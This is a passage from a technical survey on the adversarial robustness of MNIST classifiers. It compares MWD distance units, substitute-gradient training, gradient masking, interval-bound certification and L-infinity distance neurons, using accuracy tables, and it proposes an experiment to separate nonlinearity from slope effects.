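The unit compares each input $x_i$ with a stored value $w_i$, and the scale $u_i$ determines how much a mismatch matters. The output is close to 1 only if every important input matches, much like a logical AND. Some layers use the reversed unit, $1 - U(x)$. Training keeps the scales between 0.01 and 3 and the stored values between 0 and 1.

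The unit's output is $e^{-m^2}$, where $m(x) = \max_i u_i|x_i - w_i|$ is the largest weighted mismatch. Small changes to many pixels don't add up, because $m$ is a maximum. Changing a pixel by 0.3 changes its own term by at most $0.3u_i$, and the maximum can't change by more than the largest of these amounts, which is $3 \times 0.3 = 0.9$. The table compares this with the earlier linear classifier, whose weights all had size 0.05.

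| Pixels changed by 0.3 | Largest shift in the weighted sum | Largest change in $m$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 784 | 11.76 | 0.9 |

A change of 0.9 can still lower a perfect match from 1 to 0.44. The first row also suggests that these networks might be vulnerable to attacks that change a few pixels completely, since the output drops to about 0.0001 if a single pixel with a scale of 3 goes from a perfect match to a complete mismatch. Neither paper tested such attacks.

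### Training with substitute gradients

The same properties make MWD units hard to train. The maximum passes a derivative back to only one input, and the exponential is nearly flat far from its peak. Agrawal and colleagues leave the unit's output unchanged but replace two derivatives during the backward pass:

- For $e^{-z}$, they use $-1/\sqrt{1+z}$ instead of $-e^{-z}$. At $z = 9$, this has a size of 0.32 instead of 0.0001.
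- For $y = \max_i z_i$, they give input $i$ a derivative of $e^{z_i - y}$, so inputs close to the maximum also receive a signal.

With these substitutes, a network with three hidden layers of 512 units reached 96.79% accuracy on unaltered digits, compared with 86.35% when trained with true gradients. De Alfaro also trained a seven-layer version to 95.53% accuracy, so the method works at depths where the earlier RBF experiments had failed.

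### Accuracy at 0.3 and what it hides

The main comparison used the same layer sizes as the ReLU baseline, which had 0.06% accuracy under I-FGSM. Agrawal and colleagues trained the MWD networks on unaltered images only and attacked them with both true and substitute gradients:

| Attack at 0.3 | True gradients | Substitute gradients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.96% | 96.96% |
| FGSM | 94.90% | 85.88% |
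| I-FGSM | 93.27% | 78.92% |
| PGD | 92.30% | 90.70% |

Under I-FGSM, the error rate is 6.73% when the attacker uses the network's true gradients and 21.08% when the attacker uses substitute gradients. The true-gradient attack therefore missed more than two-thirds of the errors that the substitute-gradient attack found in the same kind of network.

The formula explains why the true gradient is a poor guide for attacks. Each output unit's derivative passes through only one unit in each layer below and ends at a single pixel. With ten output units, and leaving ties aside, at most ten of the 784 pixels have a non-zero derivative, and FGSM can change only those. Ten steps of I-FGSM can change at most 100 pixels, and only pixels selected at every step move by the full 0.3. This is an unintended form of gradient masking.

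The substitute gradients give nearly every pixel a direction, but they were designed for training, not for finding errors. The true accuracy at 0.3 may therefore be well below 78.92%. The PGD figures add little evidence, because they come from the AdaDelta version of the attack, which also failed against ReLU networks.

In an earlier case, gradient masking seems to have explained most of the apparent benefit. *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (2017) used a penalty to push the units of MNIST networks into the flat parts of their response curves, and reported strong resistance to adversarial examples. *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* (2017) showed that the gradients in such networks were either exactly zero or numerically unstable. FGSM succeeded once the attackers computed the gradient more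 stably.

### Guarantees from intervals

A proof avoids this problem because it does not depend on how well an attack searches. Agrawal and colleagues use interval propagation, the method described earlier for ordinary networks, with a different rule for each unit:

1. For each input, find the smallest and largest weighted mismatch that its range allows.
2. Take the maximum of the smallest mismatches over all inputs, and separately the maximum of the largest ones. These are the limits of $m$.
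3. Apply $e^{-m^2}$ to both limits to get the range of the unit's output.
4. Repeat for each layer, and compare the digits' final ranges as before.

The formula printed in the paper takes a maximum over the outputs where this rule requires a minimum. The maximum is probably a misprint, because it would put both ends of the range near 1 for any unit that ignores even one input, and so would certify almost nothing.

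At a budget of 0.2, the method guarantees more than 80% accuracy, while attacks reduce the ReLU networks to below 5%. Masking cannot inflate this guarantee, so it is much stronger evidence of robustness than the accuracies under attack. The guarantee shows that training on unaltered digits alone can make a network considerably robust.

Robustness at 0.3 is less clear, because the paper gives no guaranteed accuracy for perturbations of that size. The guaranteed accuracy stays close to the accuracy under the best attack only up to about 0.2, partly because the ranges of possible outputs widen from layer to layer. If a unit with scales of 3 matches its input perfectly, a change of 0.3 can lower its output by 0.56, and the output of a similar unit in the next layer can then fall by 0.94, almost its whole range.

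### What else changed

MWD networks differ from ReLU networks in several ways besides linearity. They have capped scales, use substitute gradients in training, and minimize squared error instead of cross-entropy. They also measure distance in the same norm that limits the attack.

Nar and colleagues object that earlier comparisons between neural networks and support vector machines with radial basis functions cannot establish whether nonlinearity or training explains the difference in robustness, because the two models differ in both. Training a support vector machine is a convex problem whose solution does not depend on the optimiser, whereas a neural network's solution does.

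Training with squared error is not enough to make a network robust, since the sigmoid networks trained with it collapsed too. The cap on the scales seems to matter a great deal. When de Alfaro raised it from 3 to 10, the networks lost robustness, though a small penalty on the network's sensitivity restored most of it. These networks all used the same nonlinear unit, so nonlinearity alone did not protect them. De Alfaro chose the cap of 3 with MNIST's nearly black and white pixels in mind.

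The sensitivity penalty uses an upper limit on how fast the outputs can change. A single MWD unit has a maximum slope of $\sqrt{2/e}\,\max_i u_i$, or about 2.6 at a scale of 3. Multiplying the limits across four layers gives about 44, compared with about 275,000 for the ReLU networks.

Adding the same kind of penalty to ReLU networks lowered their limit to between 215 and 986 but hardly improved their accuracy under FGSM. Stronger penalties stopped them from learning. De Alfaro concludes that regularisation could not replace the network's structure. But as with the gradient penalties described earlier, a ReLU network can reduce this penalty partly by shrinking its logits.

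### Distance units with a fixed slope

A later design fixes the slope from the start. In *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021) used the unit

$$u(x) = \|x - w\|_\infty + b.$$

If no input to one of these units changes by more than 0.3, its output doesn't either. A function with such a limit on its slope is called Lipschitz. The limit holds through any number of layers, so each logit changes by at most 0.3 and the gap between two logits by at most 0.6. If an image's top logit leads the next by more than 0.6, no perturbation of up to 0.3 per pixel can change the predicted class, and one ordinary run of the network proves this.

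These units are as linear as ReLUs in one important sense. As long as the same input remains furthest from its stored value, the output is an exactly linear function of that input. But the gradient has only one non-zero entry, of size 1, so its L1 norm is 1, compared with 28 for the untrained ReLU unit described earlier. If distance networks resist the attack, this is more likely because small changes to many inputs cannot add up than because the units are nonlinear.

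Zhang and colleagues trained a five-layer network on digits altered only by small random shifts. They used a hinge loss, $\max(\theta - g, 0)$, which stops penalising an image once its gap $g$ reaches $\theta$. In *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) added cross-entropy early in training and gradually removed it. The table also includes two results they used for comparison. GroupSort is an older Lipschitz network that sorts outputs within groups of units.

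| Network | Unaltered images | PGD at 0.3 | Certified at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroupSort | 97.0% | 34.0% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary units, trained on interval bounds | 97.88% | 93.22% | 91.79% |
| Distance units, hinge loss | 98.54% | 94.71% | 92.64% |
| Distance units, cross-entropy and hinge loss | 98.56% | 94.73% | 93.20% |

These results are the strongest evidence that changing the units can prevent the collapse at 0.3, because the certificates rule out gradient masking and the networks were trained without adversarial examples. GroupSort's result shows that limiting the slope is not enough, because the network must also learn wide logit gaps.

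The training was not entirely standard, however. Unlike in an ordinary network, a wider gap here guarantees a greater distance to the boundary, so the hinge loss directly rewards robustness. Certifying an image at 0.3 requires $\theta$ to be above 0.6, so the training objective already reflects the attack's size.

As with MWD units, the true gradients were too sparse for training. With them, fewer than 1% of the weights changed in a whole pass through the data. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the maximum norm with a smoother one,

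$$\|x - w\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |x_i - w_i|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

and raised $p$ from 8 to 1,000 before switching to the maximum. While $p$ is small, a wide gap does not guarantee robustness, because small changes can still partly add up. The follow-up found that the hinge loss works badly in this phase. On CIFAR-10, replacing it with the mixed loss raised certified accuracy at 8/255 from 33.30% to 40.06%, but on MNIST the gain was only about half a point.

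Ordinary units can also reach this level of robustness. Kaulen and colleagues trained them on interval bounds and achieved a slightly higher certified accuracy. Apparently, either the choice of units or the training objective can stop small changes from adding up.

### A cleaner experiment

The smoother norm suggests a way to separate the possible causes. For a distance unit with 784 inputs, the largest change in output per unit of change in every pixel is $784^{1/p}$:

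| $p$ | Steepest slope |
|---|---|
| 1 | 784 |
| 2 | 28 |
| 8 | 2.3 |
| Maximum norm | 1 |

Researchers could train networks at several fixed values of $p$ with the same layers, loss, optimiser and range of weights. They would also need a second set of networks with each unit rescaled to the same steepest slope, since $p$ also affects the scale of the outputs. They could then add or remove the exponential while keeping that slope fixed. If nonlinearity itself protects a network, the exponential should improve robustness even at the same slope. If robustness instead depends on how small changes add up, it should vary mainly with the slope relative to the logit gaps.

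The networks would also need comparable accuracy on unaltered digits, and each would need several random starts. The attacks should not rely on the network's own gradient, because changing $p$ also changes how useful that gradient is. The tests by Schott and colleagues are a good model, because they combined the range of attacks described earlier with one designed for the particular defence. Certified accuracy would give a lower bound on accuracy under attack where the certificates are tight enough to be informative.
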